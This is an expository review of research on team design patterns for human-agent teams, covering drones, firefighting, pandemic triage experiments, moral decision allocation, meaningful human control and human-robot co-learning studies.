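In the seminar slides, Van Diggelen argued that adding AI to teams inevitably disturbs the balance between autonomy and control, and proposed detecting and redirecting undesirable developments as the remedy. A library of destructive patterns would define what the software should look for, but recognising a pattern is harder than describing it. The drone would have to distinguish an overloaded operator from one who has read the message and sees no need to reply. In Rotterdam, a human observer had to judge the firefighters' workload.

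TNO defined its patterns in terms of a team ontology, a formal vocabulary for the members of a team and the relations between them. In *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming*, Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) described SAIL, a software architecture to support such ideas. SAIL adds teaming functions to a machine as separate modules, so engineers don't have to build them into each machine from scratch. They demonstrated the architecture with a proof-of-concept prototype.

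Language models may have made part of this easier. Corneli, Danoff and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns for a New Generation*, showed that systems based on them can read, write and reason with design patterns in a structured template. A machine that can use the text directly may need less hand-built vocabulary. In their experiments, humans and agents used patterns as shared starting points for choosing, reflecting on and revising actions. The patterns guided the agents without fully prescribing what they did, which is useful when a team solves a problem together but a weakness when the pattern reserves a decision for a human.

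### Who needs to know what

A diagram of who does what omits most of what team members need to tell each other, and it omits even more when several teams depend on one another. Schraagen, Barnhoorn and van Schendel addressed this problem in 2021 for "hybrid multi-team systems", their term for interdependent teams that each include humans and semi-autonomous machines. Their patterns give team members real-time information about how the teams depend on each other.

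Suppose a helicopter crew can enter a valley only after another team's drones have searched it. A division of tasks would assign the search to the drones and the flight to the helicopter. An information pattern would also specify that the crew can see how much of the valley the drones have searched, when they will probably finish, and whom to ask for a change of priority. These three items correspond respectively to observability, predictability and directability, the coactive-design requirements that the patterns are meant to support.

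Timing becomes more of a problem when the machine has no body, because physical travel doesn't limit its speed as it does a drone's. Van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht studied information agents, which observe, decide and act entirely in computer networks. Examples include spam filters, virus scanners and tools that collect intelligence.

To experiment with patterns for these agents, the researchers built the Collaborative Intelligence Analysis tool. In one scenario, someone has spotted an unknown drone near a military site. The user has to find out whether this points to an attack, espionage or a false alarm by searching sources such as social media and camera feeds. In manual mode the user does everything, which is slow and tedious. In autonomous mode simulated agents collect and process the information, and the researchers list several drawbacks:

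- The user cannot correct the agents' mistakes.
- The user cannot control which sources the agents open, although some are sensitive and open to use only in certain circumstances.
- The user cannot apply experience or intuition to point the agents in a promising direction.

A collaborative mode, in which the user and the agents do the analysis together, was a first attempt to combine their strengths. When the paper came out, the researchers were still designing more detailed patterns and had not yet tested which worked best.

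The notation is limited because it has the same symbol for supervisory control whether the human watches a drone or an information agent with access to sensitive sources. A soldier may have half a minute to notice a drone drifting towards a courtyard, but an information agent can open a private file before anyone has read the file's name, and stopping it afterwards does not restore the owner's privacy. For such an agent, the pattern's text would have to require approval before access.

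### Firefighters and a gas cloud

Beuker, Mioch and Neerincx (2021), in *Team Design Patterns for Participatory Development of First Response Human-Agent Teaming*, used patterns to ask future users what kind of machine they wanted. For the European project ASSISTANCE, they were developing software that shows firefighters where a hazardous gas cloud is and where it will probably drift. They drew various patterns and kept three, which give the software increasing responsibility. An Informing Agent keeps the firefighter up to date. An Advising Agent also recommends actions, and a Deciding Agent may make decisions and carry them out.

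The researchers described the Advising Agent pattern in full. When new sensor readings come in, the agent recalculates the cloud, recommends an action, explains why and monitors the response. The firefighter accepts or declines the recommendation. The researchers listed three drawbacks: constant suggestions may annoy people, poorly calibrated advice may distract them, and the agent can offer only advice designed beforehand.

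One of the listed advantages is questionable. The agent has to assess what a change in the gas cloud implies, but not what its own proposal implies. This makes the agent easier to build, but it leaves the firefighter to work out whether it is safe to go where the agent recommends taking new measurements.

Nineteen firefighters in leading positions, with an average of 21 years of experience, completed an online questionnaire. Eleven were hazardous-materials officers and eight were commanders or policy makers. They worked through two scenarios, a train accident with a chlorine spill and an industrial leak of sulphur dioxide, in simulated collaboration with the Informing Agent and the Advising Agent. They had to choose a route, decide whether to alert the public, position measurement teams and decide whether to warn colleagues in the danger zone.

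They rated both agents as helpful, at 4.3 and 4.1 out of 5, and preferred to have neither in only 5% of cases. They followed the Advising Agent's advice 76% of the time. Everyone accepted its route, but they accepted its measurement positions only 64% of the time. The hazardous-materials officers, who usually allocate the measurement teams, followed its advice less often overall than the others (67% against 87.5%). The gap was widest for alerting the public, where five of the officers (46%) and one of the others (13%) rejected the advice, though both groups were small.

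The researchers then showed the firefighters how a Deciding Agent would have handled three of these decisions, and asked whether they would let it make them. Of the 19 firefighters, 14 would let it warn colleagues in the field, but 14 preferred the Advising Agent for alerting the public. Opinions were more divided on moving the measurement teams. Beuker and colleagues suggest that firefighters keep control where a decision directly affects citizens. It may also matter that a mistaken warning to a colleague is easier to take back than a mistaken public alarm.

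The firefighters answered 87% of the questions about their situation awareness correctly, and the score did not depend on which agent they had. This is only weak evidence that the two patterns are equally good for awareness, because the participants were filling in a questionnaire without the pressure of a real incident, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The study is better evidence that patterns help users compare arrangements before anyone has built the machine. The same people wanted different amounts of autonomy for different decisions, which they could not have expressed in one answer to a question such as "how autonomous should the software be?"

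Beuker and colleagues concluded that all three patterns should be kept, and planned a further pattern in which work agreements determine which one applies. Leijnse developed work-agreement patterns in the same project. In these patterns, team members agree in advance whom the software should involve, how it should notify them, and whether a task should move from a human to a robot when the weather turns dangerous. Thirteen firefighters and eleven TNO specialists took part in the research. Leijnse concluded that such agreements would probably improve team performance significantly, but the evidence comes from participants' expectations and a computer simulation, and the performance of real teams was not measured.

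### The work that automation adds

An obvious objection to the patterns is that drawing tasks as divided makes automation look simpler than it is. Moving a block from the human to the machine suggests that the human has less to do, but the human also gets new work, such as briefing the machine, checking its results and keeping track of what it is doing. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004) lists managing attention and limiting the effort that coordination takes among the problems designers have to solve.

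TNO's researchers were aware of this. In *Human and AI*, a talk to Dutch human-factors specialists, Van Diggelen (2019) used radiology as an example. AI takes over some tasks entirely, such as interpreting images, and radiologists lose skill in them. In other tasks, such as planning treatment, it supports radiologists, who must keep their expertise and also learn to use the system. AI also creates new work called "AI-maintenance", such as retraining the system, and this work requires new skills.

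The notation partly addresses the objection. It has separate symbols for supervision, standby and handover, so a drawing can show that the soldier is still working after the drone takes over the survey. The notation for joint work can show two actors sharing a task without dividing it neatly. The phased-autonomy pattern includes the remaining monitoring that a simple task list would omit. A designer who uses these symbols properly will not conclude that a highly autonomous drone can be left unattended.

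The effort this work takes is harder to show. A handover gets one block whether it takes two seconds or two minutes. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that a handover may take so much effort that the team misses the moment for the decision, but this warning is in their written list of disadvantages, not in the drawing. The engagement values could help if someone defined and measured them. Van Stijn makes the related criticism that the 2020 language was poorly equipped to express the demands the work places on human thinking.

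The drawings also tend to cover only the mission itself. They usually leave out the work done between missions, often with different people, such as retraining the drone's software, revising its work agreements and keeping operators in practice. A designer can add a frame for this work, though the notation includes no reminder to do so.

The same shift is now happening on a large scale in software development. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes teams in which people write less of the code and spend more time specifying, coordinating and checking the work of AI agents. Someone who coordinates several agents has to decide what order they work in, how much autonomy they have and what evidence they must supply, and has to debug the workflow rather than the code. A drawing that assigned "write code" to the agents and "supervise" to the human would be correct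 but would leave out most of the human's work.

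## 2020 to 2023: patterns for moral decisions

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers at TNO and Delft University of Technology wrote patterns that specify who in a team notices that a moral decision is needed, who makes it and who supplies the information for it. A task list made before a mission cannot show when such a decision will arise, for example when surveying a village becomes a moral decision about the villagers' privacy.

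Van Diggelen and colleagues define moral decisions broadly, so doing nothing or leaving the choice to someone else can count as one. The commander who sent the drone to the village has therefore already made a moral decision. The researchers cite an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, beginning with the political decision to go to war. People make moral decisions throughout these stages, each using the information available at their own level, so it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for the outcome.

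### The parts of a moral decision

Van der Waa and colleagues split the work around a moral decision into four parts:

- **Moral supervision** means noticing that a situation is morally sensitive. Someone has to recognise the situation, identify the values at stake and judge whether they matter enough to need special attention.
- **Value elicitation** means making people's values explicit and transferring them to a machine, either once or repeatedly.
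- **Explaining the moral context** means telling whoever will decide what is at stake.
- **Moral decision-making** is the choice itself, such as whether the drone stays low.

The researchers also distinguish team members by what they can do. They assume that humans can both notice and make moral decisions. Ordinary artificial agents, which include most current systems, can do neither. A "partial artificial moral agent" can help with some of the work, for instance by detecting civilians and alerting the soldier. A "full" one could make moral decisions by itself at least as well as a human. In 2020, the researchers doubted that anyone would build a full one soon, if ever.

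This split lets a designer automate the noticing and leave the decision to a person, but the two tasks are less separate than the list suggests. If the drone's software classifies a lone farmer at the edge of a field as too unimportant to report, it has in effect made the decision about that farmer's privacy.

### Four ways to divide the work

In the "Human moral decision maker" pattern, the soldier monitors both the survey and its moral aspects, which may be too much for one person. The other three 2020 patterns reduce this burden, but each requires more of the machine.

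In "Supported moral decision-making", the soldier watches only for moral problems and no longer checks how the survey is going. A soldier who takes over will know less about the situation, so the drone has to explain it, and its software needs a moral model good enough to select the relevant facts. Van der Waa and colleagues give the example of a doctor who interrupts a surgical robot's operation to treat a complication. The robot points out that the treatment would reduce the patient's quality of life in a way that conflicts with the patient's stated wishes. But the explanation could bias the doctor. The researchers also concede that watching for moral problems may be as tiring as watching everything, which would remove the main reason for using this pattern.

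In "coactive moral decision-making", the soldier is on standby and free to do other work. The drone detects the civilians, hands the task to the soldier, explains what is at stake and helps with the decision, perhaps by ruling out some options. The soldier still makes the decision, but relies on the drone for almost everything that leads up to it.

In the "Autonomous moral decision-making" pattern, people state their values before the mission and the drone applies them without further help. In principle, investigators can trace each decision back to those values. This works only if people expressed their values adequately and the software represents them faithfully. People's values also change, and it is difficult to know when to ask about them again.

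The researchers note that their patterns assign work but do not settle who is legally responsible. They also note that the patterns assume humans and machines should share the work of moral decisions, so the patterns are of little use in a debate with someone who rejects that assumption.

In *Team Design Patterns for Moral Decisions in Hybrid Intelligent Systems* (2021), van Stijn, Neerincx and colleagues adapted the patterns to software that predicts diabetes. Such software may be less accurate for some ethnic groups, and correcting this usually lowers its average accuracy. In one pattern, a developer watches for the bias and decides whether to change the model. In another, the software measures its own accuracy for each group, alerts the developer when the difference between groups exceeds a preset limit, and takes part in the decision. In a more detailed pattern, the software simulates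 the possible corrections and recommends one, which the developer can accept or reject.

A developer can set that limit at, say, a 10% gap in accuracy, but no comparable number exists for the villagers' privacy. Twenty researchers at TNO, the institute that had developed the method, rated the diabetes patterns in a questionnaire, and van Stijn and colleagues concluded that people from different disciplines could use them. The researchers judged descriptions rather than working systems.

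### Ten patterns for one drone

The 2023 chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues contains ten patterns, from single tasks to combinations. In its drawings, humans have a heart that represents emotion and intuition. Machines have a heart only if they contain a computational model of morality, and it is angular because the model may be only a shallow simulation. The chapter itself uses the drone to illustrate the takeover, the ban before launch and the machine that decides alone. The other village examples in the table extend that case.

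| Group | Pattern | In the village |
|---|---|---|
| Human decides | A machine does a non-moral task | The drone flies its survey track |
| | A human does a moral task | The soldier decides how low the drone may fly |
| | A human checks that a machine stays out of moral tasks | The soldier watches the camera image for civilians |
| Joint decision | A human and a machine do a moral task together | Software predicts what the camera would reveal at each altitude, and the soldier chooses |
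| Handover | A human watches, then takes over | The soldier sees civilians and takes over the choice of altitude |
| Prior control | A human decides before the mission | The soldier bans low flight over civilians before launch |
| | Several humans decide before the mission | A commander sets a privacy rule, and a briefing officer adapts it to the village |
| | Humans decide before the mission and again during it | The ban applies, but the soldier makes the final choice when civilians appear |
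| Machine with a moral model | The machine decides | The drone weighs inspection against privacy and picks an altitude |
| | The machine recognises a moral decision and a human makes it | The drone detects that privacy is at stake and leaves the choice to the soldier |

The main choice is between real-time control, in which a human directs the machine while it acts, and prior control, in which a human sets its instructions, limits or goals beforehand. A soldier controlling a drone in real time can see who is in a courtyard but may have only seconds to think. Before launch, the soldier has time to think but has to guess what the drone will find. A ban on low flight over civilians might seem sensible then, but it could stop the drone from descending to look for an injured villager.

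Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and using real-time control for late adjustments. They suggest that this combination may also reduce the emotional harm that drone pilots suffer from killing at a distance. They don't provide evidence for this, and a pilot who confirms an attack at the last moment could plausibly suffer more.

Like a work agreement, the ban works only if the machine detects when it applies. The drawing labels this detection non-moral, but a drone that mistakes farmers for livestock will fly low over them even if the soldier made the right moral decision.

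Machines with a moral model are the most controversial group, because critics argue that a machine that makes moral decisions is not under meaningful human control. Van Diggelen and colleagues reply that if all of a machine's values come from humans, its decisions are arguably under indirect human control. They add that this may be the only feasible kind of control for highly capable machines in complex settings. The reply is hard to reconcile with the chapter's own definition of meaningful human control, under which machines make no moral decisions. A drone that only recognises the problem and calls the soldier fits that definition better.

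### Where a machine may act alone

A team can also avoid some moral decisions by limiting where it uses the machine. The chapter calls these limits the moral operational design domain, the conditions in which a system, given its design, will behave in a morally acceptable way. The term extends an idea from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself.

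The chapter's example is Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that can fire at incoming missiles without a human command. Crews use its autonomous mode only against high-speed missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. An army could similarly allow armed ground robots on open battlefields and ban them from towns. The surveillance drone might work alone over farmland but need a soldier's attention near houses.

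For some systems, the domain may be empty. If a machine can do great harm and is too unpredictable for humans to control, no context or way of using it is acceptable, and the method leads to a ban. This is useful because a designer who starts by choosing a pattern could easily assume that at least one must be suitable. But the chapter gives no procedure for showing that a domain is empty.

An enemy can also exploit a domain defined by location. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that an enemy may use human shields or hide fighters in hospitals. An enemy who knows that a robot is allowed to fire freely on open ground could bring civilians there. The robot would then be outside its permitted domain without having moved, and it would have to detect the change.

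### Triage with too few beds

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) tested how much control people felt they had under different design patterns. In November 2020, seven health professionals triaged patients in a simulated pandemic, sending each one to intensive care, to a ward or home. Four of the professionals had triage experience as volunteers, and three worked in a hospital. Patients got worse while waiting, and there were too few beds to follow the medical guidelines for everyone.

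The professionals first sorted 16 patients alone, then worked with an agent under three patterns, always in the same order:

1. In data-driven decision support, the agent gave advice and survival chances, and the human made every decision.
2. In dynamic task allocation, the agent kept the routine patients and gave the human the morally difficult ones. The human could change this division.
3. In supervised autonomy, the agent decided about every patient according to values that the human had stated beforehand. The human could watch but not intervene.

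The equivalent drones would be one that advises the soldier on altitude, one that hands the choice to the soldier only when it detects a moral problem, and one that follows values set before launch.

In the second and third patterns, a formula represented the professional's values. A patient started with 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average symptoms or 1 for mild ones. The professional could prioritize patients by age, profession, gender and family situation, and each priority added or subtracted 0.25. A score of at least 2.5 meant intensive care, and a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward.

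If a doctor gives priority to people under 60, medical workers and parents, a 40-year-old nurse with children and average symptoms scores 2.75 and goes to intensive care. A childless 70-year-old shopkeeper with severe symptoms scores 2.25 and goes to the ward. In dynamic task allocation, the agent passed patients to the human if they had the same score and only one bed was left. These two scores differ, so the agent would treat the choice as routine, though most doctors probably would not. The formula therefore determined which decisions counted as moral, as well as how the agent made decisions.

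The researchers asked participants to think aloud and interviewed them after each round, using questionnaires as a starting point. The professionals felt most in control when the agent only advised them. In dynamic task allocation, they liked being able to overrule the agent, but five of them struggled to keep an overview, partly because the agent could fill a bed they needed. Supervised autonomy made them uncomfortable, and they did not feel responsible for the agent's decisions. Stating their values beforehand did not give them a sense of control.

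Six of the seven participants liked supervised autonomy least, and the seventh wanted it only with the power to overrule the agent. Because this pattern combined full autonomy with a ban on intervening, the experiment could not separate the effects of the two. Decision support was the most popular pattern, although the paper reports in one passage that three participants preferred it and in another that all of them did.

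Explanations did little during the task because the professionals rarely read them under time pressure, though they valued them afterwards. One said that under supervised autonomy, reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Many changed their decision when the agent's advice differed from their own, yet still felt in control. The advice came from the choices of ten non-experts, who had assigned care as if beds were unlimited, but these professionals assumed it reflected what doctors generally do. One said, "All those other doctors probably know best."

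A follow-up in February 2021 tested the same three designs, this time in random order, on 21 people without medical training. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. They measured how much control participants felt they had, whether their decisions followed the guidelines, and whether those decisions matched their own stated values.

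The participants' sense of control did not differ significantly between the designs, but the decisions did. Teams followed the guidelines most often when the human and the agent divided the patients, and next most often when the agent advised. Teams with an autonomous agent followed them no more often than a human alone. Participants felt the least moral burden when the agent decided everything. These results suggest that asking operators whether they feel in control is a poor way to check a control arrangement.

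How closely participants followed the guidelines is also an imperfect measure. Some participants deliberately broke them for one patient to save a bed for a sicker patient later, and so followed them better across the whole group.

Van den Bosch and colleagues found no relation between the decisions and the values participants had stated, even when the agent made every decision with those values built in. They suspect that their method for eliciting values was unsuitable. This is a serious problem for patterns in which a machine acts on human values, because the agents in the experiment relied on the same method.

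A larger experiment supports the preference for less autonomy. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, 72 participants worked with agents in simulated firefighting. Moral trust in the agent, agreement with it and meaningful human control were all higher when the agent was less autonomous.

### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

In the project for the Dutch Ministry of Defence, van Diggelen and colleagues asked soldiers about a hypothetical unarmed, dog-shaped robot with the abilities the researchers expected such robots to have about eight years later. It could find its way and recognise images without constant supervision, but it could not cope with surprises as well as a human.

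In the scenario, an explosion has destroyed part of a block of flats in a fictional country, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team searches for victims, and another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five robots. Eight soldiers walked through the mission in virtual reality on a treadmill and returned a week later for a workshop on values.

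The researchers did not commit to a specific team design pattern in this first design round. They also left out machines with a moral model, so that moral dilemmas would be easier to see. The study can therefore help designers choose patterns, but it does not test the chapter's ten patterns.

Several soldiers wanted meaningful human control but did not want to approve many of the robot's actions. The researchers responded with a requirement to limit communication and suggested more prior control as one way to meet it. Soldiers also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Moving decisions to the briefing would reduce messages, but the soldiers would still need to know where the robot was.

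At the workshop, the soldiers mapped the values involved in the mission, including the safety of civilians and troops, privacy, speed and care. They disagreed with simply putting their own safety first. One said that if they had wanted to avoid all risk to their troops, it might have been better to stay at home. Another would always put care before speed. They wanted humans to remain responsible and the robot to have a supporting role, and they expected trust in it to grow slowly and disappear quickly.

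They also found practical problems that a diagram of roles would probably not show. The robot's camera was 70 centimetres above the ground, so it could miss victims whom a standing person would see. An enemy who spotted the robot would know that soldiers were nearby. The soldiers also doubted that the robot could move quietly enough for secret work. The researchers considered banning it from missions that require silence, which could exclude it from the intelligence team in their own scenario.

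### Blame and blurred lines

Giving a human every moral decision can be unfair to them. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed accidents with automated systems and their media coverage. The term compares a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic. A soldier who receives control of the drone two seconds before it crosses a courtyard is in the same position.

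They answer that an allocation gives a human control only if it comes with enough time and information. This condition is reasonable, but the triage results complicate it. The professionals did not feel responsible for decisions they had only watched, and van der Waa and colleagues want designers to strengthen that sense of responsibility. If designers did so without also giving operators the power to intervene, they would make the crumple zone worse, because operators would blame themselves as well as being blamed by others.

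It is also difficult to distinguish carrying out a moral decision from making one. An intelligent naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound falls somewhere between the guided torpedo and the vessel that classifies its own threats, so experts have to judge how much freedom the mine has in interpreting its orders.

The 2023 chapter also rules out "any autonomous machine behavior that influences the decision's outcome". A strict reading would prohibit most useful autonomy, because even the drone's choice of route affects which courtyards its camera records. A looser reading could permit a vessel to determine on its own what counts as a threat. A designer cannot use the notation to choose between these readings, because each task has to be coloured as moral or non-moral before the drawing can show who should do it.

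Even a well-chosen pattern does not guarantee control. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe the arrangements that would ensure it in a given context as "insufficiently understood", a problem for the coming decade of research. In the village example, someone would have to measure how long a soldier needs to notice the civilians and weigh their privacy, then check whether the drone's speed allows that much time.

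## 2019 to 2023: patterns in teams that learn together

Suppose a test measures how long a soldier takes to notice civilians on a drone's camera image. The result holds only while the soldier and the drone keep working as they did in the test. If the drone learns from each mission, it may begin to climb as soon as people come into view, because the soldier has always ordered it to. The soldier gets used to this and looks at the screen less. Nobody designed this division of work, and the written design pattern still has the soldier watching and deciding.

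Designers write team design patterns before a team starts work, but people and learning machines form habits once they are working together. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies of human-agent teams and criticised the field's general frameworks for treating a team as fixed even though roles and goals keep changing. Some researchers at TNO and TU Delft instead watched teams adapt and wrote the patterns down afterwards.

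### Co-learning and ordinary training

Co-learning means that humans and machines adapt to each other as they work together. *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) describes it as a cycle with two stages. The partners first change their behaviour in response to each other and the task, often without realising it. They then communicate about what has changed, so that they can keep what works and use it elsewhere.

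Researchers often use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) covers 77 studies under the two names. Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx distinguish these terms and a third mainly by how long the process takes and whether its results last.

| Term | Time span | Does the new behaviour last? |
|---|---|---|
| Co-adaptation | Seconds to hours | Not necessarily, and probably not in a new context |
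| Co-learning | Hours to weeks | Yes, and possibly in new contexts |
| Co-evolution | Weeks to years | For a while, but it may keep changing |

An engineer who trains a machine by itself can usually keep the data or simulator the same and stop when the machine no longer improves. Training a robot to suit a particular person is often similar. Van Zoelen's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, points out that researchers usually collect the person's preferences beforehand and treat the person's strategy as fixed.

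In co-learning, the person learns as well as the machine. The drone learns to climb because the soldier keeps ordering it to, and the soldier learns that the order is unnecessary. What each has learned goes out of date as the other learns. The team may never reach a final behaviour, so there may be no obvious time to test it.

### Digging out a victim

In the *Becoming Team Members* experiment, 24 people each worked with a virtual robot to free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. The researchers analysed data from 22 of them because of technical problems with the other two. The robot could lift large rocks and break them, while the human could lift only small ones but could foresee how the pile would fall. Each team played an easy level five times and then a harder one three times. The harder level contained a brown rock that nobody could pick up, and if it fell on the victim, the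 team could no longer succeed.

The robot used reinforcement learning: it tried actions and came to favour those that brought more reward. Eight runs are very few for this, so the researchers gave the robot three ready-made strategies: picking up all rocks, a more passive approach to large rocks, and breaking rocks. They divided the task into four phases, and the robot kept an estimate of the reward each strategy would bring in each phase.

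All these estimates started at zero, and the rewards were always negative because the robot lost points for time spent and for harm to the victim. Any strategy it had tried therefore had a lower estimate than any untried one, so the robot tried all three in the first three runs. From the fourth run on, it chose the strategy with the highest estimate.

The researchers went through videos, notes and interviews and listed 52 behaviours. They dropped those that had nothing to do with adaptation, which left 38, then merged and reworded these so that they no longer referred to rocks. This produced 23 "interaction patterns". Eighteen are sudden adaptations, such as copying the robot's action, moving close to it in an attempt to communicate, or doing something useless or harmful because there is nothing else to do. The other five are stable situations, in which the team carries on in the same way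 for a while:

- The human times their actions to make the best use of what both can do.
- The human alternates between working and waiting for the robot.
- The human stays passive and lets the robot do most of the work.
- The human prevents damage that the robot would otherwise cause.
- The human concentrates on their own task and pays the robot little attention.

These patterns are much smaller than team design patterns. They have no conditions of use, requirements or drawbacks, and some, such as being confused by unexpected behaviour, are reactions rather than ways to divide work. They are mainly useful as a vocabulary for comparing what different teams did.

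The researchers also looked at whether the human's habits affected the robot's. Seven participants learned to steer the robot by waiting on top of a rock that they wanted it to lift or break. With them, the robot had already begun to favour the breaking and large-rock strategies on the easy level. Six other participants balanced acting and waiting, and eight did not adapt to the robot at all. With these two groups, the robot shifted towards those strategies more on the harder level. This suggests that human learning shaped machine learning, but the groups were small and the researchers did no statistical test. They also could not tell how much the robot learned from its partner and how much from the rocks.

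Van Zoelen and her co-authors had expected the robot to settle on one sequence of strategies with most participants, but it did not, and the participants settled only partly. The researchers concluded that settling is the wrong measure of success when the task keeps changing. This is reasonable for a rescue team, but awkward for anyone who has to approve a control arrangement without settled behaviour to assess.

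### A robot on a leash

Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues studied physical teamwork in a similar way in *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (2021). Eighteen students crossed a field while holding a robot's leash. The robot had information about where virtual objects were hidden, and the human could see the way to the goal. A team started with 60 points, lost one every second and gained 10 for each object, so the better choice was sometimes to follow the robot and sometimes to pull it along.

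The researchers distinguished 34 types of interaction, half of them sudden changes in who was leading. Common triggers were the sound of a found object, a tug on the leash and the approach of the goal. Almost every participant had a different pattern of leading and following over the four rounds, so a pattern observed in one team may not predict well how another will behave.

An experimenter steered this robot by fixed rules. It gave way when the leash was tight and headed for the next object or the goal when the leash was loose. The robot learned nothing, so only the human could learn. Van Zoelen's thesis reports a similar pattern with robots that did learn, both the virtual one and a physical one. Teams usually kept to one way of working for a while, then switched suddenly when something happened in the task. A supervisor looking for gradual drift could easily miss such a change.

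### A person playing the robot

In *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*, Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues (2022) wrote their patterns first. A "learning design pattern" prescribes a series of interactions through which team members should learn something specific. The researchers used TNO's text format and labelled both patterns "proto".

A human and a robot searched buildings for victims after an earthquake. Only the robot could tell whether a building was damaged and clear the entrance, and only the human could treat the wounded. Halfway through, a second earthquake struck. The participants knew from their instructions that earlier inspections of nearby buildings were now out of date. The robot had no such rule and kept to its old plan.

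The analysis covers 31 participants. Between two runs of the task, 16 of them went through both patterns:

- **Situation report:** The human asks why the robot did something, and the robot displays the beliefs, goals and intentions behind the action.
- **Knowledge rule:** The human completes a rule that begins with an earthquake striking, and the robot displays how the rule would change its behaviour.

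The other 15 went straight on to the second run. Afterwards, all 16 who had used the patterns could correctly explain what the robot did after the earthquake, compared with 6 of the 15. The researchers found no effect on how fluent the collaboration felt or on how well the team performed.

A researcher in a side room played the robot, following a written protocol, a method known as "Wizard of Oz". This lets researchers study a machine that nobody can build yet, but it seriously limits this experiment's result. In the second run, the protocol had the robot respond correctly to the earthquake for everyone, whatever they had taught it. Three of the 16 participants who taught the robot wrote an incorrect rule and still got the improved robot, as did the 15 who had taught it nothing. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown that teaching the robot improves performance.

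Schoonderwoerd and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's model could not incorporate the participants' rules. They suggest other reasons for the lack of an effect on performance, such as that the lesson about earthquakes mattered little to the overall result. Four participants attributed the robot's behaviour in the second run to an added rule, although their rules had changed nothing. An operator's belief that a machine has learned a lesson is therefore not enough evidence that it has.

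The situation report also requires a machine with beliefs and goals to display. The researchers modelled the robot with explicit goals because machine learning does not give readable explanations. The robot in the rubble experiment had only a table of estimated rewards, so it could have reported that breaking rocks had the highest estimate, but not why.

### The Collaboration Book

Participants in the rubble and leash experiments could not tell the robot which habits they wanted to keep. Van Zoelen suspects this is one reason teams often abandoned habits that had worked well. Existing frameworks, such as "plays" that a team can call up by name, were little help because someone usually has to define them in advance.

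The thesis therefore introduces an ontology for patterns that emerge during the work, with a screen interface called the Collaboration Book. A person who notices a useful habit describes it in terms the machine can process, so that the machine can do its part when the situation returns. In the rubble task, an entry might be roughly that when a large rock lies on top of the pile, the human stands back and the robot lifts it.

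Van Zoelen first showed people videos of teams at work, and they were able to enter the patterns they recognised. A further experiment compared teams with and without the Collaboration Book. Teams with the book improved more over time, though this advantage disappeared in more complex situations. Their members also rated the collaboration much more highly.

People used the book to direct the machine, and the mutual adaptation seen in the other teams broke down. Van Zoelen treats this as a risk because both partners were meant to contribute, but it could be an advantage in a military team. A soldier who writes down what the drone should do when civilians appear is exercising prior control, and other people can read the entry. The human names the patterns, so the exchange is less of a discussion than it might seem. The thesis leaves it to future work to have the machine recognise and propose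 new patterns.

Research continues on how a team can keep what it has learned. *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory* (2026) is about a rescue robot that has a memory of earlier collaboration.

### Three patterns from four cases

Patterns from a single rescue game are of limited use to other designers, so at a workshop in Amsterdam in June 2022, four groups of about six people tried to extract patterns from very different cases: firefighting with robots, phone repair, wildlife monitoring, and a social robot that gives children emotional support. Each group mapped who would interact with whom and what each side might learn. Van Zoelen, Mioch and colleagues turned the results into three team design patterns in *Developing Team Design Patterns for Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2023). They use "hybrid intelligence" to mean humans and AI that depend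 on each other and improve by learning from each other.

| Pattern | Division of work | Expected learning |
|---|---|---|
| AI advisor and human performer | The software offers options. The human chooses one and comments on the advice. | The advice improves, and inexperienced humans get better at finding solutions. |
| AI performer and human assistant | The software works alone and asks for help when it needs a human decision. | None listed |
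| AI performer and human validator | The software works alone and reports information. The human checks and corrects it. | The information improves. |

Only the validator pattern fitted all four cases. The paper gives one example of the assistant pattern, a ground robot that calls a firefighter when it finds a victim it cannot deal with alone. The researchers had looked for a level of abstraction at which each pattern would suit more than one case, so the patterns generalised partly because of the procedure.

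The groups also had difficulty with abstraction. Their patterns differed in level of detail, and one pattern even specified the type of camera, so the researchers later simplified them to a similar level. Few experts from the four fields attended. Van Zoelen and colleagues warn that they may have overlooked practical constraints and made the patterns too simple. Nobody had yet tested the patterns in a working system.

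The validator pattern lists better information as an expected effect of feedback but, simplified in this way, has no step for finding out whether the feedback made something else worse. Suppose a firefighter tells the software several times that a cloud of steam is not smoke. The software learns from this and begins to miss some real smoke as well. The firefighter can't catch this by checking the software's reports, because a missed fire does not appear in them.

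### Prescriptions and records

A pattern can be a prescription, in which a designer sets out how a team should work, or a record, in which a researcher describes how a team did work. If the drone stays low over civilians without the soldier's decision, an investigator can compare the flight log with the prescription and identify a violation. A team that later works differently from a record has not broken a rule, but the record is incomplete or out of date.

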